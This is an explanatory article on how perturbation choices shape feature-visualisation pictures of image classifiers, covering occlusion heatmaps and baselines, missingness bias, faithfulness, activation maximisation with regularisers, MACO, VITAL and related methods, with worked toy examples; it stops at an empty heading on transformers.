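# Perturbation choices in neural network feature visualisation, and how far the pictures can be trusted

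## What the two kinds of picture show

Feature visualisation turns part of an image-recognition network's response into a picture, to help people study what the network has learned. Two kinds of picture are common. A heatmap scores each region of a particular photograph by its influence on an output. An optimisation procedure creates a synthesised image, usually by starting from random noise and changing it until it strongly activates one chosen part of the network. People use these pictures to debug classifiers and, in medicine, to check whether a diagnosis depends on the lesion or on something else in the scan.

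Both kinds of picture depend on a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input to see how the network responds. It might be a grey patch, a blur, added noise or a random shift of a few pixels. The choice of perturbation affects the picture, sometimes a great deal, so a reader who has only the picture can't easily tell how much of it is due to the network and how much to the perturbation.

### Inputs, outputs and units

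An image classifier turns a grid of numbers into a list of numbers. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. It outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The network's layers turn an image into probabilities. An early layer slides small filters across the image and records how well each filter matches at each position, setting negative values to zero. The next layer does the same to those records, and the last few layers combine everything into one number per category. Training adjusts the filters until the probabilities fit the labels. The filters then stay fixed, and the pictures show the network in that state.

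A unit is one neuron, channel or output of the network that a researcher is studying. A neuron produces a single number. A channel consists of one filter's responses at all positions. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, and each produces a map of 55 by 55 numbers, which a researcher can add up to get one number for the channel. An output unit corresponds to a category, such as "Pomeranian".

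Each output has two versions, and the difference matters later. The network first computes a score $S_c$ for every category $c$, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

So the score before softmax concerns one category, while the probability after softmax also depends on how all the other categories did.

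### Heatmaps: which part of this image mattered?

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a test photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's output at each position. The most probable label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. A heatmap of this photograph, which plots the Pomeranian probability at each position of the square, picks out the face.

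Invented scores for a network with just three categories show the arithmetic.

| Image | Score: Pomeranian | Score: tennis ball | Score: cat | Probability of Pomeranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Grey square over the face | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Grey square over the ball | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

The face region gets the value 0.84 − 0.21 = 0.63. The ball region gets 0.84 − 0.94 = −0.10, because removing the ball raised the output. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) read the two signs in the usual way in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a paper on flood detection from radar images. They take a drop in probability after a region is altered to mean that the network relies on that region, and a rise to mean that the region was a distraction.

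But look at the Pomeranian score in the last row. It didn't move. A heatmap made from scores would give the ball zero, and a heatmap made from probabilities gives it a negative value, for the same network and the same grey square. Neither is a mistake. One concerns the evidence for a Pomeranian and the other concerns the evidence for a Pomeranian as against the alternatives. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) draws a related distinction between "Why Husky?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and finds no consensus in the field about which sort of question a heatmap is for. (Heatmaps also go by the names saliency map and attribution map.)

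To write the grey square down exactly takes two more terms. A mask $m$ is an array with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. A baseline $b$ is the set of values that stand for "nothing here" when a pixel goes. The altered image is then

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

pixel by pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use this form in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, with a flat colour or random noise as the baseline, and a variant in which the mask controls how much to blur.

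The choice of baseline, the value that replaces a removed pixel, can reverse the pixel's apparent effect. Take a toy network with two pixels and output $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, and an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, so that $f = 1.1$. With black (0) as the baseline, removing the first pixel lowers the output by 0.2 and removing the second lowers it by 0.9. With mid-grey (0.5) as the baseline, removing the second pixel lowers the output by 0.4, but removing the first *raises* it by 0.8. The first pixel changes from weak support to strong counter-evidence even though the function is the same.

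Some heatmaps depend on a perturbation even though no part of the image is covered. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a category's score with respect to every pixel, which describes how the score responds to a vanishingly small change. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas a sliding square needs a new run for each position. In the toy network, the derivative is 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, whatever the image, so it ranks the first pixel higher, whereas deletion to black ranks the second higher. Fong and Vedaldi object that a linear classifier's derivative map is the same for every photograph, so it can hardly show what mattered in a particular one. The problem is milder in real networks, which are not linear, but they think it remains. They conclude that the meaning of an explanation depends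 largely on the meaning of the change made to the input.

### Synthesised images: what does this unit respond to in general?

A heatmap of the Pomeranian photograph leaves open what the "Pomeranian" unit would respond to in other photographs. Does it need a face, or would orange fur do? For that a researcher drops the photograph and searches for an image that drives the unit as high as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) set out the procedure in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximisation. Start from random pixels $x$. Compute how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that helps:

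$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeat until the activation stops rising by much. Because brighter pixels alone can push a unit up, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average magnitude of the real data. They worked with small networks and tiny images (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and patches of natural scenes), and most of their random starting points led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them.

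If the unit is an output, the optimiser can again maximise either its score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score. The last row of the table shows the problem with using the probability, which rose from 0.84 to 0.94 for the Pomeranian because evidence for a rival class was gone, while the evidence for a Pomeranian stayed the same. An optimiser working on the probability can likewise suppress rivals such as tennis balls, and produce an image that mostly reflects their absence. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal Distill, also reports better images from scores, but only tentatively suggests a reason, which is that softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

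The bare procedure mostly fails in larger networks for photographs. *Feature Visualization* shows the typical result, an image full of fine, high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same problem eight years later and uses the same remedy, which is to randomly perturb the image at every step of the optimisation, for example with small shifts, rotations and rescalings. A pattern that depends on every pixel being in the right place loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, but a muzzle or an ear still excites the unit. Blurring the image at each step suppresses the noise more directly.

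The Pomeranian heatmap is a comparison between the photograph and an altered copy, so it requires a perturbation. Synthesising an image of a Pomeranian also requires one, because without it the optimiser settles on noise.

Researchers still use synthesised images and heatmaps together. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) extracts features (learned combinations of units) from a classifier and visualises the one associated with golf balls. The synthesised image starts as noise, develops circular shapes and then takes on the texture of a golf ball. The heatmaps, laid over a photograph from the same category, show the dominant feature responding to the whole ball and weaker features responding to parts of the club. The club would have been hard to guess from the synthesised image.

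Both techniques are fairly old for the field. Activation maximisation dates from June 2009 and the sliding grey square from November 2013. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published a synthesised image and a derivative heatmap side by side. The term "feature visualization" took longer to settle, and the older literature uses it for both kinds of picture. Zeiler and Fergus used it for pictures that trace a unit's response back to particular photographs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) includes the grey-square heatmap under the same heading. *Feature Visualization* reserves the term for generated examples and notes that others had used it for heatmaps.

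### A perturbation removes one signal and adds another

The grey square hides the Pomeranian's face, but it also adds four sharp edges and a flat grey area to the photograph, which the network processes too. When the probability falls, the cause may be the missing face, the new square, or both, and the heatmap shows only their combined effect.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) describe a standard classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a flatworm, but labels it "crossword puzzle" when scattered patches are blacked out. They point out that this is not an unreasonable label for a picture covered in black squares. Across other images, blacking out a random half of each one makes the classifier's labels concentrate in a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

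The altered images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the images the network trained on, so its response to them may be arbitrary. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images with the same damage, reached 63.5%, so the damaged images still held enough information for that accuracy. Most of the first network's fall was probably due to the images being unfamiliar, but the comparison doesn't reveal exactly how much, because the retrained network may rely on different pixels.

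The same mechanism occurs in medical imaging. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, black out regions of a brain scan that have no bearing on the diagnosis, and the classifier's output flips from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. A heatmap built from such comparisons would give high scores to irrelevant tissue.

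Synthesised images have a similar problem, because the perturbation is meant to keep the optimiser away from strange inputs by ruling out some patterns. Blurring removes real sharp edges along with noise, so a unit that responds to fine texture may look like one that responds to soft blobs. Stronger constraints, such as a second network that produces only realistic pictures, give the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it is then unclear which parts came from the network under study.

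No choice of perturbation is neutral in this respect. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey heatmap methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They state that every method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to publish those assumptions along with the heatmap.

### Faithful and plausible pictures

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for heatmaps, saying that a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

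A heatmap that looks right to a radiologist may not show what the network relies on. For example, it may highlight a tumour even though changing the tumour hardly affects the output. The network may also have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature of the scans, in which case a faithful heatmap will look wrong to the radiologist.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an expert can't judge faithfulness by eye, because someone who knew what the model was doing wouldn't need the explanation. The viewer judges from knowledge of the photograph, such as that the dog is the subject and that faces matter for recognising dogs. A heatmap that lights up the dog's face matches this knowledge whether or not the network uses the face. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines by a fixed formula and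 has no connection to any network. The edge detector's pictures look strikingly like those of several published heatmap methods. Because objects have outlines, a drawing of outlines falls on the object and looks like a reason for the network's decision.

Even if people work better with the explanations, the explanations may not be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that reads text and highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain nothing about how the system reached its answers.

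*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the contrary view that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, because people are the ones who read the maps. It scores heatmaps by their agreement with records of where people look. This is reasonable for presenting a result that readers find natural, but it is a poor way to find out what a network has learned, since the cases worth finding are often those where the network and the viewer differ. For example, Zeiler and Fergus found a unit that responded to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front. A correct picture of that unit would score badly against records of human gaze.

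Synthesised images deserve the same suspicion. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose synthesised images show patterns unrelated to how the units respond to ordinary photographs.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any picture simplifies the computation behind it, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task instead of looking for a single counterexample. Measuring this requires another intervention. The obvious check on a heatmap is to delete the pixels it marks and see whether the output falls, which requires choosing what to replace them with.

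## Perturbations used to synthesise a unit's preferred image

A synthesised image starts as noise, so it has no removed pixels to fill in. During optimisation, the researcher perturbs the image, or the steps that build it, hundreds or thousands of times.

The basic method is still activation maximisation. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation $a(x)$, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats for a set number of rounds.

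Almost every published recipe adds a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that steers the optimisation towards smoother or more natural results. With a penalty $R(x)$, the objective becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $R$ is large for images the researcher wants to rule out and $\lambda$ sets how much activation to give up for a better-behaved picture. The objective has many separate peaks. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out, the loop can only find a local one, so the starting image and the step size affect the result too.

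### Why the bare loop produces noise

With $\lambda = 0$ the loop usually ends in fine, high-frequency noise, partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a toy unit multiplies each of 150,528 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign is invisible, but it raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. The optimiser finds such changes because they raise the activation fastest. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that alter a network's output, exploit the same sensitivity.

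The network's architecture gives the noise some of its texture. Many networks use strided convolution, in which a filter moves two or more pixels at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves along a row two pixels at a time. Every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one, so the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the gradient forms a regular grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. After 100 steps of size 0.001, some pixels have brightened by 0.4 and others by only 0.1, so the image shows a grid even though the filter weights all its pixels equally. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect because the gradient reaches only one position in each block. *Feature Visualization* identifies these two operations as an important part of the cause, and adds that nobody fully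 understands the rest.

The noise does excite the unit, so it is not an error. Zhu and Cangelosi note that networks can classify well partly by using high-frequency detail that people can't recognise, so some of what a regulariser removes may be detail the network uses on ordinary photographs. Researchers remove the noise because the reader wants to know which recognisable things excite the unit.

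Even a recognisable optimised image can lie well outside the range of photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an image to increase a model's prediction of activity in a face-selective region of the human brain. The predicted activity was about four times as high for this image as for a colour portrait. The comparison uses only one portrait, but it illustrates that the image with the highest activation need not be a typical example of what the unit detects.

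### Penalising fine detail

Total variation is the most direct penalty. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and Flovik uses it in the form

$$TV(x) = \sum_{p} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2}$$

where $p$ runs over every pixel in every colour, $h_p$ is the difference between that pixel and its neighbour to the right, and $v_p$ is the difference between it and the neighbour below. A second penalty, on the sum of squared pixel values, discourages extreme brightness.

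If a row of eight pixels alternates between 0 and 1, the differences between neighbours add up to a total variation of 7. Four black pixels followed by four white ones have a total variation of 1, so the clean edge receives a much smaller penalty. But a faint alternation between 0.45 and 0.55 has a total variation of only 0.7, less than the edge. A $\lambda$ large enough to remove faint noise therefore also penalises real outlines, and the picture drifts towards soft patches of colour.

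Blurring the image after each step works without an explicit penalty. A simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One pass removes a faint alternation between neighbouring pixels. A black-to-white edge stays fairly sharp after one pass, but after 100 its brightness takes about 18 pixels to rise from 10% to 90%, unless the gradient keeps sharpening it. In Fourier terms, any image is a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and blurring shrinks the fine ones most. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as equivalent to a penalty on each wave that depends on its frequency.

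A bilateral filter reduces this problem by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. Pixels on the far side of a strong edge get almost no weight, so the edge stays sharp while the faint alternation flattens out. Because the filter relies on contrast, it also smooths away faint real texture, such as soft fur, and can leave high-contrast noise in place.

### Moving the image between steps

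Random jitter, rotation and scaling remove noise without naming it in a penalty. At each step the researcher applies a random transformation $\tau$ before computing the gradient, so the loop climbs the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

Suppose two toy units each take a row of eight pixels as input. The fine unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1, and its best image is a set of one-pixel stripes, which gives an activation of 4. The coarse unit has four weights of +1 followed by four of −1, and its best image, four white pixels followed by four black ones, also gives 4. Shifting each image by one pixel in either direction, and filling the gap with black, lowers the coarse unit's activation to 2 or 3 and the fine unit's to −4 or −3. The average activation over the original and two shifted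 positions is 3 for the coarse unit and −1 for the fine unit.

Jitter therefore leaves the coarse pattern in place, and the stripes no longer improve the optimiser's objective. This is the purpose of jitter for most units, but it is a mistake for the fine unit, because that unit detects one-pixel stripes and a jittered run would not show them.

Rotating the image during optimisation can remove much of the noise without any other remedy. In *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) optimised an image until the network's confidence in the target class passed a threshold, turned it by 10 degrees, and repeated this for 36 turns, a full circle. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, optimising for the "soccer ball" class without rotation produced noise, while adding rotation produced an image with the hexagonal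 edges of a football. Because the pattern has to work at every angle, the picture can't show whether the unit depends on the object being upright.

The same experiments show how much the picture depends on the starting image. Li and colleagues started from plain greys between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The hexagon appeared from every start, but the pictures differed noticeably, and by eye they preferred starting values of 50 to 60. The customary mid-grey of 127 had no special advantage. For their comparison of networks they started from black, where pixels can only get brighter, and then inverted the colours for visibility. ResNet50 no longer recognises the inverted picture as the target class. Such a figure therefore shows an image that does not excite the unit, which is misleading unless the caption mentions the inversion.

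Li and colleagues' pictures did lead to a testable hypothesis, that another network, InceptionV3, associated grass with balls. Its pictures for both footballs and golf balls contained grass-like dashes. When given photographs of plain grass, InceptionV3 classified almost all of them as balls, whereas ResNet50 and a third network mostly classified them as animals.

### Changing the direction of the step

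Blurring the gradient sounds like a small variation on blurring the image, but it has a different effect. Write $g$ for the gradient and $B$ for the blur. The two procedures are

$$\text{blur the image:}\quad x \leftarrow B(x + \eta g) \qquad\qquad \text{blur the gradient:}\quad x \leftarrow x + \eta B g$$

At a peak of the activation, the gradient $g$ is zero. Blurring it gives $B \cdot 0 = 0$, so the image doesn't change and keeps any sharp edges. If the blur weakens every frequency but removes none, $Bg$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so blurring the gradient leaves the procedure's resting points unchanged. Blurring the image instead gives different resting points, because the blur changes a sharp image even at a peak.

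Blurring the gradient changes the route to a peak. Suppose that at the starting image, coarse changes raise the activation at a rate of 1 and fine changes at a rate of 3. The unblurred step points mostly towards fine detail. If the blur cuts the fine part to a tenth, the step becomes 1 coarse to 0.3 fine and points mostly towards coarse shapes. If the activation has many peaks, these two steps can lead to different ones. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards it over many steps.

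Optimisers call this preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* applies it by storing the image as Fourier coefficients $z$, one for each wave pattern, and adjusting those instead of pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves back up into an image, and $w$ multiplies each wave by a weight that is larger for coarse waves, because natural images have much more energy in coarse patterns. If $w$ is inversely proportional to frequency, then under plain gradient steps a wave with 100 cycles across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle and the same gradient before weighting. The weight applies twice, once in the gradient and once when $z$ becomes an image. The method also decorrelates the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

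The frequency weights matter more than the Fourier transform. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency representation with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm has no such weights. Without them, the transform only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would in pixels. Any improvement would have to come from weights in the code, a step rule that treats each coordinate separately, or the image jitter, scaling and rotation in the same algorithm.

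*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the optimisation or also acts as a regulariser. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the runs stop well short of a peak. If so, the picture shows what the optimiser builds early, which the preconditioner determines. The guarantee that preconditioning doesn't change the resting points is therefore not very reassuring for a run of ordinary length.

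### MACO: fixing the frequencies in advance

The Fourier recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them. Unlike images from older networks such as VGG, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Adding more transformations didn't help.

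Their method, MACO, replaces the preference for coarse waves with a fixed rule. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photos}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

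Changing only the phase can change a shape a great deal. For example, a wave of magnitude 1 and a wave of magnitude ⅓ at three times the frequency add up to a shape with flattened tops and steep sides in one alignment, and sharp peaks in another. Fel and colleagues cite perception experiments in which people recognise objects mainly from phase. The constraint removes the need for $\lambda$, and the method uses only two perturbations, random crops and added noise.

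Fel and colleagues measured the pictures in three ways, using 500 classes and three networks. The plausibility score is the distance between a synthesised image and real photographs of the class, measured in the network's own internal features, so lower is better. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, it was 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 for the Fourier recipe. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. The gap in FID was much smaller, with 231 for MACO and 250 for the Fourier recipe. Transferability is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. For pictures made from FlexiViT, it ranged across six other networks from 64% to 96% with MACO and from 25% to 61% with the Fourier recipe.

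They also removed MACO's parts one at a time, which gives the clearest numbers on what is lost by adding a regulariser. The "transparency mask" in the table fades out regions that received little gradient during the run.

| Version, on FlexiViT | Plausibility distance (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
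| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier recipe with its transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier recipe without them | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Crops and noise more than halve the class score but make the pictures look more like photographs by both measures. This trade-off is not fixed, since full MACO beats the Fourier recipe with transformations in all three columns.

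MACO can't show a preference for an unusual mix of frequencies. The best image for a unit that responds to one very regular fine texture would have most of its energy in a few frequencies, which the constraint rules out. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to show a spurious feature the network relies on, and that it would then score worse on their metrics.

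### VITAL: matching the features of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise a picture so that the network's channels have the same spread of values as they do for a set of real images, normally 50, instead of maximising activation. They criticise earlier methods, including MACO, for repetition. A picture of a dog class often contains dozens of dog faces, because each extra face adds to the score. In a real photograph, a channel that detects dog faces is strongly active in only a few places.

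VITAL sorts each channel's values before comparing them. Suppose a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions of the synthesised image, and the reference values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Each value's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. With several reference images, VITAL sorts the values from each one and averages them at each rank to get the reference values. The loss for the channel is the average squared difference, (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.037, and the full loss adds this up over the chosen layers. A picture with forty dog faces has too many high values, so its loss is high.

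Sorting discards the positions of the values, so within a layer a scrambled object can match as well as an intact one. This is consistent with the known failures, in which complex objects such as an ambulance come out poorly and a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

For an inner unit, the references are the small patches of training photographs that excite it most. *Feature Visualization* argues for optimising an image from scratch because photographs mix what causes a unit to respond with what merely accompanies the cause, and using patches as references brings this problem back. Patches that excite a beak detector may well contain grass, and matching them would put grass in the picture. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target unit, which it gets from a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Any errors in these estimates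 carry over into the picture.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on several networks, and the table gives their results for ResNet50. Accuracy is the share of pictures that ResNet50 assigns to the intended class. The last column uses CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class. DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with stored feature statistics.

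| Pictures from ResNet50 | Accuracy on ResNet50 | FID (lower is better) | Class named correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

CLIP correctly classified 68.2% of the pictures VITAL synthesised from ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, and 3.9% of MACO's. It correctly classified 64.8% of the real photographs, fewer than VITAL's pictures, so the metric evidently favours typical examples of a class over accurate depictions of it.

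A method's recognition score depends on its settings, as the results for MACO show. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised most of MACO's pictures, whereas here ResNet50 fails to recognise most of the pictures made from its own outputs. The two comparisons used different networks, resolutions and step rules. When Görgün and colleagues raised MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, its accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%, although they found the larger pictures easier to read.

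For inner units, the test compared how strongly a neuron responds to the pictures and to the 50 ImageNet photographs that excite it most. An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 means that the neuron's response doesn't distinguish the two sets, and a higher value means that the pictures tend to excite it more. Over 90 neurons, VITAL averaged 0.56, the Fourier recipe 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So the Fourier recipe and MACO, which aim for maximum activation, usually excited the neuron less than the best photographs did. This comparison is harder than the one with a single portrait in the brain-model experiment, and heavy cropping probably lowers the activation too.

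A VITAL picture depends on its reference photographs as well as on the network. For a class unit, the loss contains no class score. The label selects 50 photographs, and the optimiser reproduces the network's layer responses to them. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by mixing images of other classes into the reference set. With 20 such images, CLIP's success fell from 66.6% to 47.3% and FID rose from 59 to 113. The network and the unit stayed the same, so the change came entirely from the references. Accuracy on ResNet50, the network under study, stayed at 99.9% and so did not reflect the change.

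Relevance weighting is optional for class units. For the mushroom class "agaric", the unweighted picture shows a whole mushroom, while the weighted one shows mainly the cap and its colouring. Görgün and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a picture that people understand easily and one that is closer to what the network uses.

### Learned image generators, and how strong a regulariser to use

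An image generator can be an even stronger regulariser. The researcher trains a network to turn a short code into a realistic image, then searches over codes instead of pixels for one that excites the unit. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt instead. A fixed diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into pictures) draws the prompt, and the gradient of the chosen neurons' activations passes back through the picture to update the prompt. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) arranges the generator's codes by the activations they produce, so that changing a code directly gives an image the unit prefers, without a new optimisation for each image.

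A generator trained only on ordinary scenes can't easily draw a strange one. If a "Pomeranian" unit responds to orange fur without a dog, the generator may add the dog, because orange fur usually appeared with one in its training pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that prompts lose information about the image, especially for inner units, which often have no good verbal description. It also argues that hand-designed regularisers introduce their own biases, and proposes a way to steer a diffusion model without a prompt.

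*Feature Visualization* orders the methods by how strongly they regularise the image. With no regulariser, the result is adversarial noise. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned generators follow in increasing strength, and the strongest option is to search the dataset for photographs that excite the unit. Stronger regularisation makes the picture more recognisable, but also makes more of its content depend on something other than the unit. A photograph found by searching the dataset is realistic in every detail, but the unit affects only which photograph is chosen.

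The right strength of regularisation depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a spurious cue should prefer weak regularisers and accept ugly pictures, since a strong one may remove the cue. Someone who wants to label a unit quickly can use stronger regularisation. Both would benefit from making the picture at two or three strengths, with different kinds of regulariser. A feature that appears only with a generator or only with one set of reference photographs is weak evidence about the unit. A feature such as a hexagon is better evidence if it persists when the starting grey, transformation and penalty change, though realism alone doesn't establish faithfulness.

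### Starting from a photograph

The loop can also start from a real image, which turns the question from what a unit responds to in general into what it responds to in this photograph. Without a constraint, hallucinated detail spreads over the whole image. If the constraint keeps the pixels close to the original, the changes become too faint to see. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) avoids both outcomes by measuring closeness inside the network:

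$$\max_x \;\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \,\big\| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\|$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of a layer $\ell$. The same random crop and noise apply to both images at each step.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change, which is the reason for leaving pixel space. For example, a plain image with every pixel at 0.4 is $0.2\sqrt{N}$ from one with every pixel at 0.6, where $N$ is the number of pixels, but an image with stripes of 0.4 and 0.6 is only $0.14\sqrt{N}$ from either. A penalty on pixel distance therefore penalises faint patterns only lightly, and the optimiser spreads them over the background. The early layers of a network detect edges, so they respond very differently to the stripes than to plain grey. A penalty on distance in those layers keeps most changes on the relevant object, though the hallucinations return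 if the penalty is applied in a very deep layer.

The weight $\lambda$ has a useful range. Outside it, the picture either shows no influence from the photograph or doesn't change. The range varies much more between networks than between photographs, so a researcher can find it once for a given layer and reuse it. A step size that works when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph in the first few steps that it never returns. Weighted Fourier coefficients worked better than the other ways of storing the image. MACO, with its magnitudes now taken from the photograph, gave noisier pictures with less contrast.

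The method is useful for investigating mistakes. In one example the network classifies a barber shop as a truck, and exaggerating the "truck" score reveals that a wrinkled curtain resembles the side of a truck. But the procedure also adds features that were never there. When *Feature Accentuation* raises the scores that a photograph of an iguana suppresses most, school-bus features appear on the iguana, although the network had detected none in the photograph. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly hardly changes. The size of the change therefore doesn't measure how much of the feature the photograph contained, and the paper recommends using a heatmap to fade out the regions that did not contribute to the original response.

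### Several pictures for one unit

A single synthesised image shows one way to excite a unit, and there may be others. *Feature Visualization* makes several images at once and adds a diversity term that penalises them for resembling each other. For each image it computes a table $G$, in which $G_{ij}$ multiplies the responses of channels $i$ and $j$ at every position and adds up the products. This records which features occur together, regardless of where. The term is the negative of the similarity between the tables of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

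$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} u_a \cdot u_b$$

where $u_a$ is the table of image $a$, written out as a single list of numbers and scaled to length 1. The optimiser maximises this together with the activation.

For one unit in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the ordinary picture shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, but all of them show fur. Photographs also support the broader reading that the unit responds to fur, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another unit responds to cats, foxes and cars.

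The diversity term is itself a perturbation choice, and because it pushes the pictures to differ, it can introduce unrelated details, commonly eyes. An alternative is to group the reference photographs first and make a picture for each group. Görgün and colleagues used this method to make separate pictures of mattresses and racing cars for a ResNet50 channel that responds to both.

### Transformers and sparse-autoencoder features

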